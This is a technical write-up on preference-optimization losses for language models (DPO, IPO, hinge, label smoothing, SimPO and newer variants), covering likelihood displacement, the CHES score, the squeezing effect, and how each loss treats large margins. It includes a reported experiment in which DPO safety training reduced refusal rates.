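Here p is a token's probability, W is its unembedding and s is the hidden state. The sum runs over all tokens z other than the chosen and rejected ones. The first three terms are never negative, so the chosen token's probability can fall only through the last two. One lowers it when the chosen and rejected unembeddings point in similar directions, and the other when the unembeddings of likely tokens z are aligned with W_c − W_r.

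In the three-token example, the terms without ‖s‖² add up to 2 + 0.4 − 2 − 0.6 = −0.2, as in the table. The ‖s‖² term comes from training the unembeddings, which the example left out. The hidden state that produces the probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 is about (1.24, 1.79), so this term adds 2.4. If the unembeddings trained at the same rate as the hidden state, the chosen token would gain probability. Displacement of a single token therefore requires the hidden state to respond much more strongly to training than the unembeddings do. This is plausible in a large network, where billions of parameters shape the hidden state, but the unconstrained features assumption doesn't determine how large the difference is.

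A second theorem shows that, among tokens other than the chosen and rejected ones, those with the largest W_z · (W_c − W_r) gain the most. The log-probability of each such token z rises in proportion to this dot product, apart from a constant that is the same for all of them. Language models tend to encode aspects of meaning as directions in the space of these vectors. If "No" and "Never" share a direction for negation, subtracting one vector from the other removes much of it, and the remaining direction may align with "Yes" as well as it does with "No".

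As support, Razin and colleagues split W_c − W_r into a part along W_c and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six reported combinations of model and token pair. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the lengths were 0.16 along W_c and 3.14 perpendicular to it. For "Sure" over "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, they were much closer, at 0.67 and 0.71. The comparison is a weak test, because for two unembeddings of equal length, the perpendicular part is longer whenever the angle between them is below 90 degrees.

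If both responses in a pair lose probability, some response outside the preference data must gain it. This conflicts with a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which states that a gradient step on the DPO loss doesn't change the probability of a response absent from the data. The theorem therefore can't hold in general for a language model.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

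The model computes one hidden state for each token it predicts in a response. Razin and colleagues show that when responses have many tokens, the change in the chosen response's log-probability also depends on products between these hidden states. Products between two hidden states from the chosen response mostly push its probability up, while products between one from the chosen response and one from the rejected response mostly push it down. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. In the models and datasets they checked, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

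Setting all the coefficients to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden states along the chosen response, and H_r the sum along the rejected response. Then

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖².

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

Razin and colleagues describe CHES as a measure of how similar two responses are, but it also depends on their lengths. Two identical responses have a score of zero, which makes sense because their gradients cancel and the pair has no effect on training. The score is positive only if H_r extends further in the direction of H_c than H_c itself does, which can happen when the rejected response is longer. Suppose every hidden state is the same unit vector, and the chosen and rejected responses have n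 and k tokens. The score is then n(k − n). With 100 chosen and 200 rejected tokens it is 10,000, and with the lengths exchanged it is −20,000.

Real hidden states differ, but over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Pairs with high scores therefore tended to have a longer rejected response. A length-normalized version of the score divides the first term by nk and the second by n², so it is zero for any lengths if all hidden states are the same.

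To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a separate copy of each model on each subset for one epoch. For every model they tried, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen responses gained probability in the subsets with low scores and lost a great deal in those with high scores. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preferences.

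Two other measures of similarity failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the second was the inner product of their final hidden states. Chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset that these measures selected. Razin and colleagues did not test the difference in length. The score in this test was not normalized for length, so some of its success may come from identifying pairs with long rejected responses.

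### Training on a single prompt

In each of their simplest experiments, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompts came from the Persona dataset and asked whether the model would say a certain statement. The researchers first trained each model to reproduce given answers to 1,000 such prompts (one epoch of supervised fine-tuning), then ran DPO for 100 steps with β = 0.1.

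For each pair of tokens, the experiment had ten runs with different prompts, and the results include only runs in which the loss fell at every step. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two points in training, averaged over runs. The other columns show the same measure for runs without the supervised stage and for runs with IPO in place of DPO.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | DPO after supervised fine-tuning | DPO without it | IPO |
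|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

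The largest fall in probability in the first results column was benign because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. By step 100, "yes" with a leading space had gained 0.69, and "yes" without one had gained 0.26.

The catastrophic cases occurred early and did not last. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average by step 5. By step 25, the main gain was 0.90 for "no" with a leading space, and "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens with the largest gains in any run. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", tokens such as "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained probability by step 5 in some runs. By step 25, "Sure" had gained 0.85 in all of them.

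The falls in the table are often measured from a peak reached during training, so a fall doesn't always mean a net loss. In four of the six rows, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps of DPO following supervised fine-tuning than before the first step. For example, "Yes" in Gemma-2B fell from 0.99 to 0.77 during training, yet finished 0.71 above its initial probability. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so these four rows don't show displacement over the whole run. They do show that the chosen token can temporarily lose probability while the loss keeps falling.

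One type of run, Llama-3-8B without supervised fine-tuning, went through a complete cycle. "Sure" had gained 0.88 in probability by step 5, " certain" had gained 0.93 by step 25, and "Sure" was back by step 100 with a gain of 0.99. The theory describes only the direction of change at a given moment, so it doesn't predict such reversals. Ordinary DPO training visits each pair only a few times, so a model may stop in a phase that it would have passed through in 100 steps on one prompt.

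### Training a model to refuse

The most serious case of displacement that Razin and colleagues report occurred in safety training. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, refuse more of them. They kept 435 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and used 85% of those for training.

Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the winner. The models already refused so often that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. For example, the two responses to a request for an email promoting a pyramid scheme were short refusals that differed only in wording.

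One epoch of DPO with β = 0.1 lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. After training, Llama wrote the pyramid-scheme email, although both responses in the training pair declined to. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the change.

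Two refusals, such as "No" and "Never", share most of their meaning, so training a model to prefer one over the other can suppress what they have in common. The length-normalized CHES score supports this account, since pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals usually scored higher than mixed pairs. Refusal rates also fell after training on only the pairs of two refusals, or on only the pairs of two non-refusals.

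#### Filtering the data or adding a supervised term

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first was to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The second was to keep all the pairs and add a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The third was to replace the data with SORRY-Bench's human-labelled responses from various models, pairing a refusal with a non-refusal. The table gives the change in the average log-probability of the chosen responses, in nats.

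| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO, 5% of pairs with lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose the most |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability with filtering and became more likely with the supervised term. The log-probability of the chosen response is therefore a poor guide to the harm in this experiment. In the filtered run, the lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless.

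The design leaves some doubt about why filtering worked. The training set had about 370 pairs, so 5% is roughly 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32. If the filtered run also lasted one epoch, it made a single update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Loosening the filter changed both the content of the pairs and the number of updates. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would have separated the two explanations, but Razin and colleagues do not report such a run. Fewer updates might explain why refusals did not fall, but would not readily explain why they rose.

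The learning rate also matters. For the original dataset, the researchers tried five values and chose the largest one that left the loss lower after training than before. This was 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 50 times the rate in their UltraFeedback experiments. A lower learning rate might have reduced the refusal rate less. Training on the human-labelled pairs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so that comparison changes the learning rate as well as the data.

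Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, where displacement may often be benign rather than catastrophic. They leave open whether filtering by CHES improves models in such settings.

### Similar responses, limited capacity and prior fine-tuning

Razin and colleagues review other causes that earlier studies proposed. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) and Pal and colleagues (2024) attributed displacement to pairs of similar responses. Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that a small edit distance between the responses can lead to displacement. Such pairs occur in practice. In an example from *DPO-Shift*, the two responses are the same sentence about a character fetching a coke from a cooler, with a few words added in the chosen version.

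Shared tokens also caused displacement in the bag-of-words example from the previous section. This is consistent with the CHES results, which show that edit distance predicts displacement poorly across a varied dataset, where most pairs differ in many words.

Tajwar and colleagues also pointed to limited model capacity and to training on many pairs at once. A model with too little capacity can't adjust each response separately, so a change meant for one pair also affects others. In a 2024 follow-up to the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues suggested that the supervised fine-tuning before DPO causes the drop. That stage often trains on the chosen responses, making them unusually likely, so their probability has more room to fall.

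The single-prompt experiments show that none of these conditions is necessary for displacement. Even a temporary fall in the chosen token's probability is enough to show this. The chosen token lost probability with only one training pair and one token per response. Limited capacity can't be the reason, because Llama-3-8B had 8 billion parameters to fit a single pair and had already given "Yes" a probability of 0.99. The falls also occurred in the models that skipped prior fine-tuning.

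Razin and colleagues prove that adding training pairs can make displacement worse when responses are one token long. Suppose "No" is the chosen response to one prompt, while for another prompt "Yes" is chosen and "Sure" is rejected. If the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "Sure" on the first prompt too, and the two prompts have similar hidden states, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "No" on the first prompt. This happens even though the pairs don't contradict each other, because raising the probability of "Yes" on one prompt also raises it on the other.

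### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed a different cause of displacement, which they called the squeezing effect. Because of the softmax function, lowering the probability of an unlikely token sends most of the freed probability to the token that is already most likely, and other tokens can lose probability too.

An example with four tokens, whose logits are free parameters, shows how this works. The first column of changes in log-probability comes from a step that only lowers the rejected token, and the second from a step that also raises the chosen token with equal weight, as DPO does.

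| Token | Probability | Lowering the rejected token only | Lowering it and raising the chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.80 | +0.15η | −0.09η |
| Chosen | 0.10 | −0.55η | +0.91η |
| Other | 0.09 | −0.56η | −0.09η |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −1.64η | −1.09η |

The first step raises every logit except the rejected token's, each in proportion to its token's probability. The most likely token's logit rises the most, and after normalization only that token gains probability, so the chosen token's probability falls even though the step did not target it.

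In the second step, the chosen token's probability rises because the direct push on it outweighs the squeeze. Razin and colleagues prove that this always happens for a single pair of one-token responses when the hidden state is fixed. The chosen token's log-probability then changes in proportion to 1 − p_c + p_r, which is never negative. They conclude that squeezing doesn't fully explain displacement, and that an explanation has to include changes in the hidden states.

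This conclusion is too strong for longer responses. The bag-of-words model has no changing hidden state, but its chosen response still lost probability. The products between hidden states that define the CHES score also come from changes to the unembeddings, not from changes to the hidden states. When a response has several tokens, a step that lowers a rejected token in one context can affect chosen tokens in other contexts, where no equal and opposite change cancels the effect. Squeezing may therefore contribute to displacement in ordinary training.

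*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the idea to DPO's surprising behaviour on responses that the model did not write. It notes that machine unlearning and some reinforcement learning methods also push probabilities down, so the effect isn't specific to DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models the rejected term as training with a negative learning rate, and reports that a simple logistic model reproduces squeezing faithfully. However, reproducing the effect of the rejected term alone doesn't amount to reproducing displacement, because the DPO loss always contains the chosen term as well.

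*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models to easy rejected responses. The paper argues that the factor σ(−m) in DPO's gradient often damps the rejected response's gradient too little. The factor doesn't depend on how unlikely the rejected response was before training. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.27 after the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities has grown by 10 nats, even if the rejected response started with a log-probability of −300.

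### Displacement under a loss with a finite best margin

Likelihood displacement also occurs under IPO, whose loss is lowest at a finite margin. IPO replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between the margin h and a target of 1/(2β). Razin and colleagues used β = 0.01, which puts the target at 50 nats.

In the single-prompt experiments, OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01 under IPO, nearly the same fall as under DPO. Most other falls were smaller than under DPO, but the results aren't directly comparable because the IPO runs used a learning rate ten times lower to keep training stable. In the refusal experiment, both losses used the same learning rate, and the chosen responses lost more probability under IPO than under DPO, 73.4 nats for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama. Refusal rates also fell, and, as with DPO, filtering the data prevented this.

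The lack of a finite best margin therefore does not cause displacement. For a single pair, the two losses both move the parameters along g_c − g_r as long as widening the gap lowers the loss, and they differ only in step size. Under gradient flow from the same starting point, they follow the same path at different speeds. In the three-token example, the chosen token starts losing probability at the first step, when h is still zero and the lack of a minimum has had no effect.

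Losses differ in where they stop widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and a gap that keeps growing can deepen displacement. In the example, a loss that stopped at h = 1 would leave the chosen token with a probability of 0.41, but at h = 5 its probability would be only 0.013. In the GPT-2 run described earlier, both responses also kept losing probability over 1,000 epochs as the gap widened. This doesn't always happen, though, and in several single-prompt runs the chosen token recovered with further training.

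The IPO results don't show whether a much smaller target would prevent displacement. A target of 50 nats allows a very large gap, and a short run may end long before the gap reaches it. Razin and colleagues also tried larger values of β, which give smaller targets, in the single-prompt setting, but the log-probabilities then hardly changed during training. Those runs therefore offer little evidence about a model that learns the preference and then stops.

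## Losses with a finite best margin or a cap

Preference losses differ in what they do to a pair once the model ranks it correctly. The logistic loss keeps widening the margin. A hinge loss has no effect once the margin reaches a threshold. A squared loss has a finite best margin and pulls larger margins back toward it. Several published variants seem to limit the margin but behave like the logistic loss once the margin is large, so one has to check the gradient of each.

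### IPO's fixed target

Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) to keep the KL penalty effective when all labels agree. Let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and let p(y ≻ μ) be the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from μ. IPO starts from the objective

maximize E[p(y ≻ μ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is the RLHF objective with p(y ≻ μ) as the reward, so its optimum has the same form. For any two responses y and y′, the best log-ratio gap is

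h = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)] / β.

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the best gap never exceeds 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1.

A dataset contains labels, not these probabilities. Azar and colleagues therefore enter each pair twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, the label counts as 1 and the target for h is 1/β. With the rejected response first, the label counts as 0 and the target is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

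½ · [(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))², with slope 2(h − 1/(2β)).

The slope is negative below the target and positive above it. At β = 0.1, the target for h is 5 nats. Since m = βh, the target margin is 0.5 for every β, which corresponds to a preference probability of only 62% in the Bradley–Terry model.

Under IPO, if a share p of the labels favours response A, the gap h that minimises the average loss is (2p − 1)/(2β). With 80% agreement and β = 0.1, this gap is 3 nats, compared with 13.9 nats under DPO. With complete agreement, it rises to 5 nats under IPO but becomes infinite under DPO.

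The step from probabilities to labels is exact only if both responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ. The OLMo 3 pairs described earlier don't meet this condition, because different models wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The loss still has a target of 1/(2β) on such data, but its solution might not maximize the original objective.

Azar and colleagues also prove that the objective's solution is the only minimizer of the loss, provided the dataset covers every response the reference model can write. Without that coverage, many models reach zero loss. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model, and the data compare only the first two, of which the first is the chosen one. At β = 0.1, the loss is zero whenever the trained model makes the first e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.004 and 0.396 satisfy this, and so do 0.01,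 0.00007 and 0.98993. A finite target for the gap therefore doesn't keep the chosen response likely, which is consistent with the displacement that Razin and colleagues found under IPO.

### IPO and DPO on toy problems

Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on bandit problems, in which a model chooses one of a few actions and there is no prompt or text. The simplest is the earlier case of two responses, in which one response is always preferred and β has no effect on DPO's optimum. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, IPO's optimum gives the preferred one a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% for β = 0.1, 62% for β = 1 and 51% for β = 10.

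For the next tests, they trained policies over three actions, a, b and c, using Adam for 18,000 steps and ten random seeds per setting. In the first dataset, a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c, once each. DPO moved all the probability to a for every β they tried, but IPO did not when β was large. If the reference model treats the three actions equally, IPO's exact solution at β = 1 gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

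The second dataset was meant to show what happens to an action, c, that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO reduced c's probability to zero for every β, while IPO reduced it by an amount that depended on β. The dataset as printed can't produce this result, because it contains only a beating b and b beating a. Both losses are therefore lowest when the odds between a and b match the reference model's, and neither has any gradient with respect to c's logit. Adding one comparison in which c loses to a would create quasi-complete separation and give the reported behaviour.

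A final test used four actions with known preference probabilities. Action 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. Action 1 beats action 2 99% of the time but loses to actions 3 and 4 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured action 4 and DPO favoured action 1. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference, but this explanation is incomplete. If every pair appears equally often, the scores that minimize the logistic loss rank the actions by average win rate. Action 4's average is 75% and action 1's is about 50%, so fully trained DPO should also favour action 4. DPO's reported choice must have another cause, such as an uneven sample of comparisons.

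The first three-action test clearly supports the claim that β controls IPO's solution and not DPO's when labels agree. But the policies in these tests could set each action's probability freely and were trained for thousands of steps on a few comparisons, so the results mainly confirm the algebra.

### Hinge loss

A hinge loss has no gradient beyond a threshold. In its DPO form, with the threshold at 1, it is

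loss = max(0, 1 − m).

The hinge loss has a slope of −1 when the margin m is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 corresponds to h = 10 nats. The loss has no single best margin because every margin of 1 or more gives zero loss. If something else moves the margin from 1 to 6, the loss does not pull it back.

The hinge loss's gradient doesn't shrink as the margin approaches the threshold. Under gradient flow, a single free margin starting at 0 reaches 1 at t = 1 with the hinge loss and at t ≈ 2.7 with the logistic loss. The hinge loss can therefore widen small margins faster, even though it stops earlier.

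The hinge loss hardly distinguishes between strong and weak preferences. The average loss is lowest at m = 1 whether 51%, 80% or 99% of labels favour response A. IPO's target, by contrast, falls towards zero as the labels approach an even split.

Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a hinge loss in SLiC-HF, an early alternative to RLHF. They apply the threshold to the raw difference log π(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x) and add a supervised term to keep the model close to its fine-tuned version. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that comparing raw log-probabilities removes the reference model from the preference term. Under SLiC, a pair that the reference model already separates by more than the threshold has no preference gradient, whereas in the DPO form every pair starts at m = 0 and has to gain 10 nats.

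### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with probability ε. Applied to DPO, where it is known as conservative DPO, it gives

loss = (1 − ε) · log(1 + e^(−m)) + ε · log(1 + e^m).

This loss is the earlier one for conflicting labels with p = 1 − ε, so the best margin is m = log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1 this is 2.20, or h = 22 nats at β = 0.1. Matching IPO's target of 5 nats would require an ε of about 0.38, which would mean assuming that more than a third of the labels are wrong.

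The pull back towards the best margin is weak because the slope never exceeds ε, however large the margin, whereas IPO's slope grows in proportion to the excess. Real disagreement among the labels lowers the best margin further. If 80% of the recorded labels agree and ε = 0.1, the smoothed share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the best gap falls from 22 to 10.5 nats.

### Distillation from a reward model

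The same target for every pair ignores how much better one response is than the other. Fisch and colleagues instead take the target from an explicit reward model. If r̂ denotes its scores, the loss for a pair is

loss = [r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r) − m]².

The slope is 2(m − Δr̂), where Δr̂ is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, so the best margin is Δr̂. With Δr̂ = 2 and β = 0.1, the best gap is 20 nats. The loss does not directly use the preference label, so it also works on unlabelled pairs. The best margin is negative if the reward model scores the rejected response higher.

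The targets are finite, but they grow with the reward model's margins. If further training widens the score difference from 2 to 5, the target for h rises from 20 to 50 nats. Distillation thus moves the problem of margin growth into the reward model. Fisch and colleagues also propose training against a family of reward models, which reduces dependence on any one model's errors.

### Losses that look bounded but are not

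#### SimPO's target margin

SimPO, the variant that uses average log-probabilities per token, has no reference model and subtracts a constant C inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(m − C), where m = β · [log π(y_c|x)/|y_c| − log π(y_r|x)/|y_r|]

and |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The constant works like the target margin in Llama 2's reward-model loss, so it is not a cap. Chen and colleagues describe SimPO's target margin as a way to prevent over-optimization, but it increases the gradient at every margin.

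#### An allowance for annotator errors

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers favour each response, so the probability of the recorded label is 0.05 + 0.9σ(m), and the loss is

loss = −log(0.05 + 0.9σ(m)).

This limits the loss on a mislabelled pair. When the model strongly favours the response labelled as worse, with m = −10, the logistic loss is 10, but this loss can't exceed −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0. The gradient on such a pair is also smaller. At m = −5 it is 0.11, compared with 0.99 under the logistic loss, so a few wrong labels have less influence.

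On a unanimous pair, however, the loss keeps falling towards −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05 as the margin grows and never reaches it. At m = 5 the gradient's size is 0.0063, nearly the same as for the plain loss. When labels conflict, the allowance raises the best margin. With 80% agreement it is 1.61 instead of 1.39, because the allowance accounts for some of the disagreement as random answers. With 95% agreement or more, there is no finite best margin, whereas the plain loss has one for any agreement below 100%.

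#### The noise correction in robust DPO

Robust DPO, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), assumes that a known share ε of the labels is flipped and corrects for it:

loss = [(1 − ε) · log(1 + e^(−m)) − ε · log(1 + e^m)] / (1 − 2ε).

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary logistic loss on the clean labels. For a single recorded label, its slope is −σ(−m) − ε/(1 − 2ε). As the margin grows, the first term vanishes but the second stays constant. With ε = 0.1, the size of the gradient tends to 0.125, which is about 2,750 times that of the plain loss at m = 10. Under gradient flow, a single margin therefore grows in proportion to training time, rather than to its logarithm as with the plain loss, and the loss falls without limit.

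Robust DPO and label smoothing are easy to confuse because they combine the same two terms. Label smoothing adds the second term and robust DPO subtracts it, so they have opposite effects at large margins. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labels the smoothed loss "robust DPO".

#### The losses compared at β = 0.1

Each slope in the table is for a single recorded label. The target-margin row uses DPO's margin because SimPO has no reference model and its loss does not include h.

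| Loss | Slope with respect to m | Best h in nats, all labels agree | Best h in nats, 80% agree | Effect at large margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −σ(−m) | No finite value | 13.9 | Keeps widening, with a vanishing gradient |
| Target margin of 1 | −σ(1 − m) | No finite value | 21.5 | Keeps widening, with a vanishing gradient |
| 10% random answers | −0.9σ(m)σ(−m) / (0.05 + 0.9σ(m)) | No finite value | 16.1 | Keeps widening, with a vanishing gradient |
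| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | −σ(−m) − 0.125 | No finite value | 19.5 | Keeps widening, with a constant gradient |
| Hinge, threshold 1 | −1 below m = 1, 0 above | Any value from 10 up | 10 | Stops |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | σ(m) − 0.9 | 22.0 | 10.5 | Pulls back weakly |
| IPO | 200(m − 0.5) | 5 | 3 | Pulls back in proportion to the excess |
| Distillation, Δr̂ = 2 | 2(m − 2) | 20 | 20 | Pulls back in proportion to the excess |

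### Margins that differ from pair to pair

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 adjust the loss for each pair. Of the five below, only SLIME has a true cap.

#### AMaPO

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, start from SimPO and replace its constant C with a value that depends on how a pair compares with the rest of its training batch. If the batch has an average margin μ_r and a standard deviation σ_r, a pair with margin m first gets

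γ = max(0, μ_r · (μ_r − m)/σ_r).

The added margin is then β · e^γ if γ is positive, and zero otherwise. A pair above the batch average gets no added margin. Deng and colleagues describe this as suppressing the pair's gradient, but the pair is still trained with the plain logistic loss, whose gradient never reaches zero.

The formula also treats similar pairs very differently. With β = 3, close to the best value in the paper's experiments, and a batch with an average margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a pair with m = 1.1 has a gradient of size 0.25. A pair with m = 0.9 gets an added margin of 3.3 and a gradient of size 0.92, although the model ranks both correctly by almost the same amount. If the batch average is negative, the signs reverse, and the added margin goes to pairs above the average instead of the badly ranked ones below it.

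Deng and colleagues tested their method on four starting models, two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.4 to 4.4 points higher than SimPO's. When they removed the rule that sets the added margin to zero, the win rate fell from 26.3% to 22.3% for the base version of Llama but rose from 46.1% to 48.6% for the instruction-tuned version. So the evidence is mixed on whether easing off on well-ranked pairs helps.

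#### γ-PO

γ-PO, the method that Sun, Wu and colleagues propose, does nearly the opposite. It gives larger target margins to pairs that the model already separates clearly, on the theory that their labels are more reliable, and smaller ones to ambiguous pairs. For each batch it picks targets γ_i that lower the total logistic loss, with a penalty that keeps them from spreading too far apart.

Without that penalty, and with the average target held fixed, the best targets would make m_i − γ_i the same for every pair. A pair with a margin of 5 would get a target 4 higher than a pair with a margin of 1, and their gradients would be equally large. The penalty weakens this effect, but the method still does more to keep large margins growing than a constant target does.

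Sun, Wu and colleagues argue that γ-PO amounts to label smoothing with a rate ε that adapts to each pair. In their formula, ε has the same sign as the change in the target when the margin is positive. An ambiguous pair whose target falls would then have a negative ε, the reverse of smoothing. The formula also matches only the values of the two losses, not their gradients, so label smoothing's finite best margin doesn't carry over to γ-PO.

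Added to SimPO, γ-PO raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 to 1.9 points on three of four models and by 5.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B. The standard errors were about 1.5 points, so the three smaller gains could be chance. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the gains ranged from 2.2 to 6.7 points, and three were at least 5.8. AMaPO reduces the pressure on well-separated pairs and γ-PO increases it, yet both are reported to improve on SimPO, so these results do not show that limiting large margins is what helps.

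In the same work, a Mistral model on UltraFeedback had an average margin of 0.18, by SimPO's definition, and 90% of pairs had margins below 0.84. A cap at 1 would therefore have left the gradients of more than 90% of the pairs unchanged.

#### MADPO and preferences over preferences

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), or MADPO, first trains a reward model, then uses its score difference Δr̂ to weight each pair's DPO loss. The weight is based on the ratio σ(c · Δr̂)/σ(Δr̂), where c depends on the size of Δr̂, and piecewise rules control it at the extremes.

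If both possible labels occur in their true proportions and the reward model is correct, weighting by this ratio changes the best margin from Δr̂ to c · Δr̂, because a label appears with probability σ(Δr̂) and multiplying by the weight turns that into σ(c · Δr̂). For Δr̂ = 3 and c = 0.5, the best margin falls from 3 to 1.5. But with only one recorded label, the weight multiplies the logistic loss by a positive constant, 0.86 in this example. This changes how fast the margin grows, but the pair still has no finite best margin.

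*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) adds labels that show which of two preferences is stronger. The target margin for the stronger pair is the weaker pair's current margin, which the method treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. This target rises whenever the weaker pair's margin grows, so it does not cap the margins.

#### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a hinge with a sigmoid. Let Δ be the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, without a reference model. With their settings, the preference term is

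max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(−2.5(Δ − 1)).

The gradient has size 1.19 at Δ = 0, 0.81 at Δ = 1 and 0.22 just below 1.5. It is exactly zero from 1.5 on, so this term has a true cap. The strictness of the cap depends on how Δ is defined. In the main text, Δ uses the log-probability of the whole response, while in the appendix it uses the average per token. With the per-token average, two responses of 200 tokens reach the cap only when their total log-probabilities differ by 300 nats.

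The full loss has two other terms, which stay active beyond the cap. One raises the probability of the chosen response with a constant gradient, and the other raises the probability of very unlikely tokens in the rejected response. The gap can therefore still change after the preference term has stopped affecting it.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations, and then on Arena-Hard.

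| Model | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.92 / 11.1 | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.15 / 11.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME was ahead in every comparison except the one with DPO on Arena-Hard using Llama. The Arena-Hard differences between SLIME and DPO are small relative to the reported uncertainty of 1 to 2 points.

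In an ablation of SLIME on Gemma, removing the cap lowered MT-Bench from 6.15 to 5.90 and Arena-Hard from 13.1 to 12.4. Removing the term that supports the chosen response lowered them much more, to 5.21 and 11.1. All runs used the same random seed, so the small effect of the cap may be noise. Most of SLIME's advantage seems to come from the term for the chosen response, not from the cap on the gap.

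### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

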